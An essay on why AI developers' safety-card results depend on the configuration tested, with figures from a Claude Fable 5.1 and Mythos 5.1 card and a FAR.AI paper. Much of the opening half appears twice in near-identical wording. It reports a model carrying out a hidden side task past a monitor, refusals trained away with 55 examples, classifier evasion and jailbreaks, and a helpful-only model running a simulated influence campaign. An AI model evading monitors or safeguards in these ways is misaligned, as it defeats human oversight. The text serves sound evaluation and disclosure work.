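# How AI developers' safety results depend on the configuration tested, and why their safety cards are hard to compare

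## What a safety card measures, and why developers test more than one configuration

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the model's safety tests, capabilities and safeguards. There are two broad kinds of test. Capability tests measure what the model can do at its best, such as whether it can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Behaviour tests measure what it does in use, such as how often it assists a harmful request, refuses an acceptable one or is tricked by an attacker. Each result is for a particular configuration, meaning everything the testers fixed beyond the model's name, such as the version, the standing instructions, the tools, the time budget and the protections switched on. Changing the configuration can change the result, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of two models.

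Safety cards grew out of the "model card", a document of one or two pages that *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed for each released model. The paper's examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. It pointed to electronics datasheets, which give a component's performance under different test conditions, and aimed to let users compare models. In 2022 Meta published a prototype "system card" for the ranking of the Instagram feed because a product contains many models, rules and interface choices that a card for one model leaves out, according to *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026). OpenAI adopted the name for its generative models, and a footnote in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits both the model card and Meta's system card. By June 2026 the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and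 Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The cards grew longer without adopting a common format. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) warns that the differences in structure will confuse people who try to compare products, and *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of a large number of model cards that often lacked complete sections on evaluation and limitations.

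### The layers of a deployed product

The model is only one of the parts that make up a chatbot. These parts differ between developers, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the protections against the most serious risks nascent. Testers can remove or replace most of the parts, and each removal affects the result differently.

The most basic part of a configuration is the snapshot, the model as saved at one point in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products built on one model, gives results for the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. But the experts who probed the model for help with biological weapons generally worked with an earlier one. Readers have to trust Anthropic's claim that this snapshot is representative, since an earlier snapshot can do better or worse than the released model.

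Training also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. To test the model without these refusals, developers make a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but lacks that training. How much this changes a result depends heavily on the test. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's openly downloadable Llama 3 models on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused 85% of the harmful requests in a standard set called AdvBench before the extra training and 6% afterwards. Its score on a multiple-choice quiz about hazardous chemistry stayed at 64%. Trained refusals barely affect a knowledge quiz of this kind, because the questions are bland enough that models answer them anyway.

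Anthropic found that refusals lowered its model's scores on longer and more openly dangerous tasks, including expert probing, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests on known biological weapons. It therefore took several of those scores from the helpful-only version. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and Anthropic suspects that it was scientifically sloppier in some ways than the ordinary model.

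The next part of the configuration is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model before the user's first message. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, the safety instructions in the prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. A test without the prompt measures the bare model that other companies rent, so its results will tend to look worse than the chat site's.

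The reasoning setting determines whether the model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and for how long. More reasoning can improve some safety results and worsen others. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out a hidden side task without a monitoring model catching it, the model succeeded 22% of the time with reasoning off and 13.9% with it on.

Many products now let the model act as well as talk, through a harness, which is software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. Even a small change to the harness can change a capability score. On ExploitBench, where the model builds attacks on the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 of 16 graded steps in a single uninterrupted attempt. When the harness prompted it to continue each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. Anthropic used the benchmark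 authors' harness instead of its own, and cautions that the figures may not be comparable with leaderboard entries produced under vendors' deployed conditions. For many products, outsiders lack the information to account for such differences. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 deployed agents, or systems that carry out tasks with tools, and found agent-specific system cards for only four. For the other 26, readers have at best some results for the underlying model.

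Classifiers are separate models that look for harmful exchanges and flag or block them. In Fable 5.1, a small detector reads the main model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a second model. The results from the detector and the second model together determine whether the exchange is blocked. A capability test has to be run with the classifiers off to measure the main model, because otherwise it mostly measures the classifiers. But turning them off in a test of everyday usefulness will make the product look more willing to help than it is, since the classifiers block some benign work, as Anthropic acknowledges.

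Test results also depend on what happens after a request is flagged. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests in place of Fable 5.1. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them, and Anthropic does not report a separate result. A capability score with this sort of fallback in place is largely the score of a different model. If the product blocked flagged requests instead, the same test would presumably give a score close to zero.

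Account monitoring works over days or weeks, across many exchanges. Anthropic lists threat intelligence and rapid responses to new jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's protections) among its measures against biological misuse, and it required Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days, as thezvi notes. A test that sends thousands of prompts and counts the answers omits these measures because there is no real account to suspend. To that extent, the resulting rate probably overstates what a persistent offender could obtain.

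### Why several configurations

No single arrangement of this stack will serve every reader of a card. The most serious reason for testing without the protections is that they may fail. Bowen and colleagues list ways this can happen: jailbreaks, services that let customers train a model further and so weaken its refusals, and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) by hackers or insiders. In each case the attacker ends up with something close to the unprotected model, so that model's capability is what matters. A test of the finished product can miss it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that product-level protections can hide the full extent of a model's capabilities from outside evaluators. They regard this as one reason to give such evaluators helpful-only models and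 the power to switch classifiers off.

An ordinary user, however, never uses the stripped model. Someone who wants to know how likely a chatbot is to give a teenager dangerous advice, or to refuse a harmless medical question, needs results from tests with everything in place. A company that builds its own product on the developer's programming interface (API) is in between. It writes its own system prompt, so results from the developer's chat site are of little use to it, and it needs results for the model without a system prompt.

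Some customers also receive a version with fewer safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as Fable 5 for general use and as Mythos 5, with certain safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. It did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. For these partners, the results with safeguards off describe the product they actually use rather than a worst case.

Engineers also compare configurations to find out which layer is preventing harmful responses. If a product assists with 1% of harmful requests, the developer needs to know whether the model refused the other 99% or a classifier caught most of them, because the two have different weaknesses and drawbacks. Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. If nothing else changed between the versions, a difference in their results can be attributed to that training.

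Developers also have a self-interested reason to test several configurations. A developer with six configurations can choose which result goes in the summary and which in an appendix. Low danger scores reassure regulators, while high cyber scores impress security firms, and a developer can get both from one model without reporting a false number. Samadi makes the general point that the organisation releasing a model can define the conditions under which others will judge its claims. Charnock and colleagues think that lasting outside access to the same model would make it harder for developers to publish only the best runs. Having this choice does not mean a developer has abused it, and the reasons given above for testing several configurations are all good ones. But a reader who sees one figure should ask which others the developer could have published.

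### The argument for reporting results before and after mitigation

In a FAR.AI position paper, Bowen and colleagues call on developers to report both "pre-mitigation" results, from a model that refuses nothing, and "post-mitigation" results, from the model as users get it. They count both trained refusals and the filters placed around the model as mitigations, so their pre-mitigation model is a helpful-only one. A developer that reports results with "safeguards off", however, may have removed only the filters and kept the trained refusals. The two configurations are easy to confuse. Anthropic's 2026 card describes both the helpful-only version and Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, though Mythos 5.1 still refuses many malicious requests.

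Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results each mislead on their own. Testers cannot find every jailbreak, so a low rate of harmful answers after mitigation sets only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do. It also doesn't indicate how bad things would be if the protections failed. Pre-mitigation results can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether a restricted release would be safe. Even a reassuring pre-mitigation result doesn't show whether the safeguards work, which matters for later models. If a harmless model readily complies with dangerous requests, its developer learns that the refusal training will not hold for a more capable successor.

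Bowen and colleagues would accept an open release, in which anyone can download the weights, only if the model lacks dangerous capabilities. A model that has them but consistently refuses harmful requests may be fit for sale through a controlled API, with strong protection against theft and great caution about letting customers retrain it. If a dangerous model complies with harmful requests, the developer should improve the protections before releasing it in any form.

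The researchers tried the scheme on four models from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75% on the chemistry quiz, but when asked 39 openly dangerous questions on the same subject, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with 10 to 15%. Measuring capability alone would have missed this difference. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 55% on the quiz, so measuring compliance alone would have missed a difference in how much harm their answers could do. The demonstration is rough. The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation versions and used the quiz as a stand-in, 10 to 15% of 39 questions is only four to six questions, and they say their danger thresholds were arbitrary. I think it illustrates the logic well enough, but I would not judge any of the four models by it.

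## What a safety card measures, and why developers test more than one configuration

An AI developer publishes a system card with a new model to report the model's safety tests, capabilities and safeguards. Capability tests measure the most the model can do, such as whether it can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Behaviour tests measure how it acts in use, including how often it assists with harmful requests, refuses acceptable ones or falls for an attacker's tricks. Both kinds of result apply to a particular configuration, which is everything the testers fixed beyond the model's name, such as the version, standing instructions, tools, time limit and active protections. Changing the configuration can change the results, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of two models.

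Safety cards began as "model cards" of one or two pages, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed for each released model in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and presented at a conference in January 2019. Their examples covered a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. They wanted users to be able to compare models, and took as a precedent the datasheets for electronic components, which give performance under different test conditions. In 2022 Meta published a prototype "system card" for the ranking of the Instagram feed, because a product contains many models, rules and interface choices that a card for one model leaves out, as Samadi (2026) recounts in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*. OpenAI uses the same name for the cards for its generative models, and a footnote in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator, credits both earlier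 kinds of card. By June 2026 the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The cards grew longer without adopting a common format. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Blueprints of Trust* that the differences in structure will confuse people who try to compare products, and *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of a large number of model cards, which often lacked complete sections on evaluation and limitations.

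### The layers of a deployed product

A chatbot is made up of several parts, and the model is only one of them. The parts differ between developers, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the protections against the gravest risks nascent. Testers can remove or replace most of the parts, and each removal affects the result differently.

The most basic part of a configuration is the snapshot, the model as the developer saved it at one point in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products built on one model, gives results for the final snapshot unless otherwise stated. But the experts who tested whether the model could help with biological weapons generally worked with an earlier snapshot. Anthropic calls that snapshot representative, but readers have to trust Anthropic on this, since an earlier snapshot can perform better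 or worse than the released model.

Training also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. To measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, developers make a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but hasn't had that training. How much this changes a result depends heavily on the test. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's openly downloadable Llama 3 models on just 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Before the extra training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused 85% of the harmful requests in a standard set called AdvBench; afterwards it refused 6%. Its score on a multiple-choice quiz about hazardous chemistry stayed at 64%. Trained refusals barely affect this kind of knowledge quiz, because the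 questions are bland enough that models answer them anyway.

On longer and more openly dangerous tasks, however, Anthropic found that refusals lowered its model's scores. This happened in expert probing, in trials of how much the model helps people, and in automated tests on known biological weapons, so Anthropic took several of those scores from the helpful-only version. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and Anthropic suspects that it was in some ways sloppier in its scientific work than the ordinary model.

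Results also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model before the user's first message. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. A test without that prompt measures the model alone, which is what other companies pay to use, so its results will tend to look worse than the chat site's.

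The reasoning setting determines whether the model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and for how long. The effect of more reasoning varies across safety results. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out a hidden side task without a monitoring model catching it, the success rate was 22% with reasoning off and 13.9% with it on.

Many products now let the model act as well as talk, through a harness, which is software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. Even a small change to the harness can change a capability score. On ExploitBench, where the model builds attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.80 of 16 graded steps in a single uninterrupted attempt. When the harness urged it to keep trying each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. Anthropic used the benchmark authors' harness instead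 of its own, and cautions that the figures may not be comparable with leaderboard entries produced under vendors' deployed conditions. Most developers of agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) publish nothing this specific. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 deployed agents and lists only four with a system card of their own. For the rest, readers have at best some results for the underlying model.

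Classifiers are separate models that look for harmful exchanges and flag or block them. In Fable 5.1, a detector reads the main model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a second model. Their combined outputs determine whether the exchange is blocked. A capability test run with the classifiers on mostly measures the classifiers, so measuring the main model requires turning them off. But turning them off in a test of everyday usefulness makes the product look more helpful than it is, because the classifiers block some benign work, as Anthropic acknowledges.

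A model's score also depends on what happens after a classifier flags a request. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests in place of Fable 5.1. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them, and Anthropic does not report a separate result. A capability score with this sort of fallback in place is largely the score of the older model. If the product blocked flagged requests instead, it would presumably score close to zero on the same tests.

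Account monitoring works across exchanges, over days or weeks. Anthropic lists threat intelligence and rapid responses to new jailbreaks (ways of talking a model past its protections) among its measures against biological misuse. It also required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, as thezvi notes. A test that sends thousands of prompts and counts the answers leaves these measures out, because there is no real account to suspend. In this respect, the resulting rate probably overstates what a persistent offender could get away with.

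### Why several configurations

No single configuration of this stack will serve every reader of a safety card. The most serious reason for testing a model without its protections is that they may fail. Bowen and colleagues list ways this can happen: jailbreaks, services that let customers wear away a model's refusals by training it further, and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) by hackers or insiders. In each case the attacker gets something close to the unprotected model, so the relevant measure is that model's capability, which a test of the finished product can miss. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that product-level protections can hide the limit of a model's capabilities from outside evaluators. Evaluators get a better idea of that limit if they can query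 a helpful-only model or switch the classifiers off.

An ordinary user, by contrast, never uses the stripped model. Someone asking how likely a chatbot is to give a teenager dangerous advice, or to refuse a harmless medical question, needs results from tests with everything in place. A company that builds its own product on the developer's programming interface (API) falls between these two cases. It writes its own system prompt, so results from the developer's chat site are of little use to it, and it needs figures for the model without a system prompt.

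Some customers also receive a different product. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as Fable 5, for general use, and as Mythos 5, with certain safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. It did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. For those partners, test results with those safeguards off describe the product they use rather than a worst case.

Engineers also compare configurations to find out which layer is blocking harmful requests. If a product assists with 1% of harmful requests, the developer will want to know whether the model refused the other 99% or a classifier caught most of them, since the two have different weaknesses and costs. Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. If nothing else changed, a difference between the versions' results reflects that training.

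Developers also have a self-interested reason to test more than one configuration. A developer with results from six can choose which to put in the summary and which in an appendix. Low danger scores reassure regulators, while high cyber scores impress security firms, and a developer can report both for one model without publishing a false number. Samadi makes the general point that the organisation releasing a model can define the conditions under which others will judge its claims. Charnock and colleagues think that lasting outside access to the same model would make it harder to publish only the best runs. The existence of this choice does not show that any developer has abused it, but a reader who sees one figure should ask which others the developer could have published.

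### The argument for reporting results before and after mitigation

For these reasons, Bowen and colleagues' position paper calls on developers to report both "pre-mitigation" results, from a model that refuses nothing, and "post-mitigation" results, from the model as users get it. Mitigation here includes trained refusals as well as filters placed around the model, so the pre-mitigation model is a helpful-only one. A developer that reports results with "safeguards off" may have removed only the filters and left the trained refusals in place. Anthropic's September 2026 card blurs this distinction by describing both the helpful-only version and Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, though Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

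Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results are each misleading on their own. Testers cannot find every jailbreak, so a low post-mitigation rate of harmful answers sets only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do. It also doesn't indicate how much harm would be possible if the protections failed. Pre-mitigation results can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether a restricted release would be safe. Even when they show that a model is harmless, they don't show whether it still readily complies with dangerous requests after refusal training, which would be a warning about the refusal training its more capable successor will get.

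Bowen and colleagues base their release recommendations on both a model's capabilities and its refusals. They would accept an open release, in which anyone can download the weights, only if the model lacks dangerous capabilities. A dangerous model that consistently refuses harmful requests may be fit for sale through a controlled API, with strong protection against theft and great caution about letting customers retrain it. If a dangerous model complies with harmful requests, developers should not release it until they have improved its protections.

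They tried the scheme on four models from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75% on the chemistry quiz, so a test of capability alone would have rated them about the same. But when the researchers asked 39 openly dangerous questions on the same subject, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with 10 to 15%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 55% on the quiz, a difference in potential for harm that a test of compliance alone would have missed. The demonstration illustrates the logic but is too rough to support a judgement about any of the four models. The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation versions and used the quiz as a stand-in, 10 to 15% of 39 questions is only four to six questions, and they admit that their danger thresholds were arbitrary.

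The paper also surveys what developers disclosed. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) condensed the survey into a web page, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which is dated July 2025 but describes disclosures as of early 2025.

| Developer and model | Results before mitigation | Results after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed | Detailed |
| OpenAI, Deep Research | A "medium" risk rating, with a card promised | No detail yet |
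| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, from "low-refusal" versions that Anthropic did not define | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Yes, with little on method |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence reporting no "meaningful uplift", version unclear | The same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen | None | Basic |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None | None |

The survey does not show how developers rank in late 2026. Anthropic, for example, now tests with and without safeguards and notes which product each result comes from. The survey's finding that developers use terms loosely is less out of date. Meta, for example, had described some cyber tests as running "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused requests.

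Some people who think in terms of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to operate in a given setting, object to the demand for testing more than one configuration. They think a developer can stop testing once it has one good argument, either that the model cannot do the dangerous thing or that the protections reliably stop it. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also inform longer-term strategy. That is fair, but they concede more than they need to. Inability can be a sufficient argument for a given release, since a model that cannot help an attacker stays harmless when its safeguards break. But an argument from protections is not enough by itself, because it rests on tests that yield only a lower bound. It is also becoming harder to argue that models lack dangerous abilities. Anthropic already treats its leading models as able to help people with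 basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, so it depends on its protections in that domain.

A narrower objection is that creating and storing a helpful-only model is itself hazardous. Bowen and colleagues' only answer is that developers should guard it well. They also accept a second narrow objection, that their scheme addresses misuse by people but does little about models that might deceive their testers.

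### Two layers and one delivered rate

In a hypothetical example, developer A's model assists with 5% of harmful requests, and A's classifier misses 10% of those answers. The delivered rate, meaning the share of harmful requests for which assistance reaches the user, is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%. Developer B's model assists with 0.5% of harmful requests and B has no classifier, so its delivered rate is also 0.5%. If both developers publish only the delivered rate, their products look equally safe.

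Suppose someone finds a way around A's classifier, or A switches it off for a trusted customer. A's rate then rises to 5% while B's stays at 0.5%, a tenfold difference that the delivered rate didn't show. But B's advantage comes entirely from trained refusals, which anyone who stole the weights could probably remove with little effort, as the Llama experiment with 55 examples suggests.

A's figure of 0.5% also depends on how the classifier was tested. Multiplying the two rates works here because the 10% is the share of harmful answers from the model that the classifier missed. If a developer instead measures the classifier on all harmful requests, multiplying assumes that the two layers fail independently, which they may not. The delivered rate could then be anywhere from zero, if no request gets past both layers, to 5%, if every request that gets past the model also gets past the classifier.

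Even a correctly measured 0.5% is an average over the testers' requests, whereas an attacker looks for the requests most likely to succeed. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, A's model assists 50, and the classifier misses 5 of these answers. If the five requests share a disguise, such as a coded vocabulary, an attacker who discovers it will use it every time, and their success rate could be close to 100%. Attackers can also repeat their attempts. At 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, of at least one success, and an attacker who learns from each block should do better.

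The second layer can still add a lot of protection. Disguising a request enough to get past the classifier may confuse the model and make its answer useless. Finding a prompt that both evades the classifier and gets a useful answer is harder than finding one that does either alone. A can show how much harder only by letting skilled attackers make a stated number of attempts on the complete system and publishing the resulting rate next to the 5% for the model without its classifier.

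## One model released as two products: the Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one set of model weights as two products, with one safety card for both. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra classifiers that flag requests for risky work, which Claude Opus 4.8 usually then handles instead. Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people and organisations and relaxes some of those restrictions. Since the weights are identical, any difference between the two products' results must come from chance or from the configuration around the model.

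Mythos 5.1 is itself available in more than one form. At release, life scientists could have its biology restrictions relaxed through one verification programme, while the programme for cybersecurity specialists was due to include the model in "the near future". Claude Enterprise customers also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches.

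### How the card chooses a configuration

Anthropic chooses which configuration to test in each chapter. It generally tests Mythos 5.1 when the model's underlying capability matters and Fable 5.1 when ordinary users' experience matters. It ran the cyber capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off because raw capability is most relevant to the risk assessment. It ran the prompt-injection tests, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, on Fable 5.1, the version most people will use. For harmful requests, it tested both the bare model on its API and the model on claude.ai.

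To find out whether the model could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version that no customer gets. The test simulates a campaign lasting several weeks on social media platforms, with obstacles such as account bans. At the hardest level, the helpful-only version earned a median of 29.5 points out of 32 for a campaign to depress turnout for a candidate, and 28.5 for one to inflame social divisions. The helpful-only version of the previous model, Mythos 5, had earned 24.0 and 23.5. The ordinary model refused to take part. Anthropic considers the scores inconclusive as evidence of a dangerous capability because they are close to the maximum score and the targets were simulated people.

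The product names change meaning from section to section of the card, so readers can easily lose track of which configuration a result belongs to. In Section 1, Mythos 5.1 relaxes "certain" safeguards, but in Section 1.4 it has no safeguards. In Section 4, on harmful requests, the two names are interchangeable unless Anthropic distinguishes them. Where it does, Mythos 5.1 means the API without a system prompt, and Fable 5.1 means claude.ai with one.

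| Part of the card | What "Mythos 5.1" means | What "Fable 5.1" means |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The model with certain safeguards relaxed | The model with additional safeguards |
| Section 1.4, on the choice of version | The model with no safeguards | The model as the public gets it |
| Cyber capability | The model on the API, all safeguards off | Not scored |
| Harmful requests | The API without a system prompt, production safeguards off | claude.ai with its system prompt, production safeguards off |
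| Test of fallback | All classifiers on except those for cyber, with blocking | All classifiers on, with fallback |

Anthropic applies the Section 4 definitions inconsistently, even within Section 4. The main table of harmful requests gives both the API result and the claude.ai result in a row labelled Fable 5.1. The table on elections gives both in a row labelled Mythos 5.1, with a note that the claude.ai result came from Fable 5.1. In the summary of the chapter on catastrophic risks, Anthropic similarly attributes every evaluation to the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but several of the biology scores come from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot.

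Most chapters begin by describing what Anthropic tested, so readers can usually tell what a result refers to. But when someone quotes a figure elsewhere without that description, a result for "Mythos 5.1" could come from the helpful-only version, the ordinary model with its safeguards off, or the ordinary model with most of its classifiers on.

### A ranking that reverses

In the card, configuration most clearly affects results on single harmful requests. Anthropic sent each model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted a response as harmless if it did not help with the requested harm. It also sent acceptable requests on the same sensitive subjects and counted the refusals. In the table below, the failure rate in brackets is 100% minus the harmless response rate.

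| Model | Harmless responses, API without system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% ± 0.73 (5.33%) | 99.53% ± 0.08 (0.47%) | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% ± 0.16 (3.66%) | 98.54% ± 0.14 (1.46%) | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% ± 0.15 (3.33%) | 99.20% ± 0.07 (0.80%) | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% ± 0.21 (3.06%) | 99.54% ± 0.07 (0.46%) | 0.01% | 0.59% |
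| Mythos 5 | 97.09% ± 0.20 (2.91%) | Not offered there | 0.03% | Not offered there |

On the API, Fable 5.1 has the worst result of the five models. It fails about 46% more often than Opus 5, the model Anthropic released just before it. But on claude.ai, Opus 5 fails about three times as often as Fable 5.1. These differences are hard to see in the harmless response rates, which all lie between 94% and 100%.

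The reversal is too large to be sampling noise. The table's caption does not define the margins, but the card's election test suggests they are 95% confidence intervals. Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67% ± 0.66 points on that test's 300 harmful prompts, and ±0.66 is what a 95% interval gives for one failure in 300. If the main table uses the same kind of interval, Opus 5 leads by 1.67 ± 0.75 points on the API, and Fable 5.1 leads by 0.99 ± 0.16 points on claude.ai. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 differ by only 0.01 points on claude.ai, so the table gives no reason to prefer either.

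Fable 5.1's margin of error on the API is more than four times as wide as Opus 5's, which suggests that Anthropic collected fewer responses for it. The margins omit any error from how the models were run or graded. Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers, while the figures for models with optional reasoning, such as Opus 5, combine runs with and without it. Most of the API gap between the two models comes from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical detail meant to reduce harm. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of these answers counted as failures even though they discouraged drug use. A grader with a more favourable view of harm reduction would presumably find a smaller gap.

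The system prompt on claude.ai is the obvious cause of the reversal. With it, Fable 5.1's failure rate fell by a factor of 11, compared with 2.5 for Opus 5. But this doesn't show that Fable 5.1 follows safety instructions better. Anthropic describes the prompt as a near-final version of Fable 5.1's own, and if Opus 5 ran with a different one, Fable 5.1 may have had the better prompt. Testing both models with both prompts would show whether the difference came from the model or the prompt.

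The relevant ranking depends on the product, and an average of the two columns would not describe any product. A company that builds on the API supplies its own system prompt. If that prompt is short and only covers, say, the company's opening hours, the API column is the better guide, and Fable 5.1 ranks last in that column.

The safety instructions have a drawback, since every model refused acceptable requests more often on claude.ai than on the API. Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate rose from zero to 0.34%, while its failure rate fell by 4.86 points. How much the increase matters beside the fall depends on how many requests are harmful. If 100 out of 10,000 sensitive requests were harmful, the system prompt would, at these rates, prevent about 5 harmful answers and cause about 34 needless refusals. That may still be a good trade, as a refusal is usually a small nuisance.

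### Longer conversations

Differences between configurations can be much larger in conversations of several turns. For these tests, Anthropic's policy experts specify a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

In the child-safety conversations, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time on the API and 100% on claude.ai. The single-request test on the same subject barely showed this weakness, with scores of 99.90% and 99.98%. In some of the longer conversations, the model accepted the user's claim of an academic or protective purpose and described grooming tactics in practical detail. Anthropic argues that a bad actor would gain little from this, because literature on protecting children contains the same detail, but it still encourages API developers to add their own protective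 instructions.

Fable 5.1's 84% has a margin of ±6 points, and Opus 5 scored 86% on the API and 99% on claude.ai, so the 84% is not evidence that Fable 5.1 is worse than its predecessors. That margin implies a test of roughly 140 conversations. If the claude.ai test was the same size, its 100% score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

The gap is even larger for conversations about suicide and self-harm, where Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 60% (±14) of the time on the API and 94% (±7) on claude.ai. Before launch, Anthropic had changed the claude.ai system prompt to correct weaknesses its reviewers found in this area, including a tendency to validate self-harm as a way of coping. If Anthropic wrote the new instructions with the test conversations in view, the 94% somewhat overstates how well the model behaves in other conversations. The system prompt made no visible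 difference on elections, where the rates were 90% on the API and 88% on claude.ai. Because the gap varies by topic, no standard correction can convert an API result into a claude.ai result.

The tools matter too, and which model refuses malicious work more often depends on the test. With the tools and system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. When the models could operate a computer, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of harmful tasks and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%. The two tests used different requests, so tools alone may not explain why the order changed.

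### What both columns leave out

Anthropic ran the tests for both the API and claude.ai columns without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time detectors and later monitoring and investigation. The claude.ai column measures the model with a system prompt, which is only part of what a user of the site encounters. The API column also omits the classifiers that API customers get with Fable 5.1.

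The production safeguards would presumably lower the failure rates but cause more refusals. Anthropic reports that they helped in the longer conversations, where Mythos 5.1 had done worse than Mythos 5 on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, but it doesn't say by how much. A third column for the complete product would show how many harmful answers reach users and how many acceptable requests the system refuses. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the remaining 0.47% on claude.ai the safeguards block.

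Leaving out the classifiers is defensible in a table meant to track the model's own behaviour from release to release, because classifiers could hide a decline in the model, such as the one on the API here. But the headline claude.ai figure of 99.53% should not be quoted as the safety rate of claude.ai.

### Cyber scores for one product and an inference for the other

Anthropic reports cyber capability scores only for Mythos 5.1, which it tested through the API with all safeguards off. The most striking result comes from a test it developed with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The model starts from 50 categories of crash in Firefox 147 and tries to build an attack that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%), compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5.

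The 98% result comes from a test that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the process sandbox and other defences that normally surround it, and uses flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. It therefore doesn't show how often Mythos 5.1 could break into an up-to-date browser. Another test, on open-source software, gives the model no known flaw to start from and scores finding flaws and exploiting them separately. Mythos 5.1 reached the highest grade of exploit on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. But it was no better at finding flaws, which it did in 78.7% of attempts, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5.

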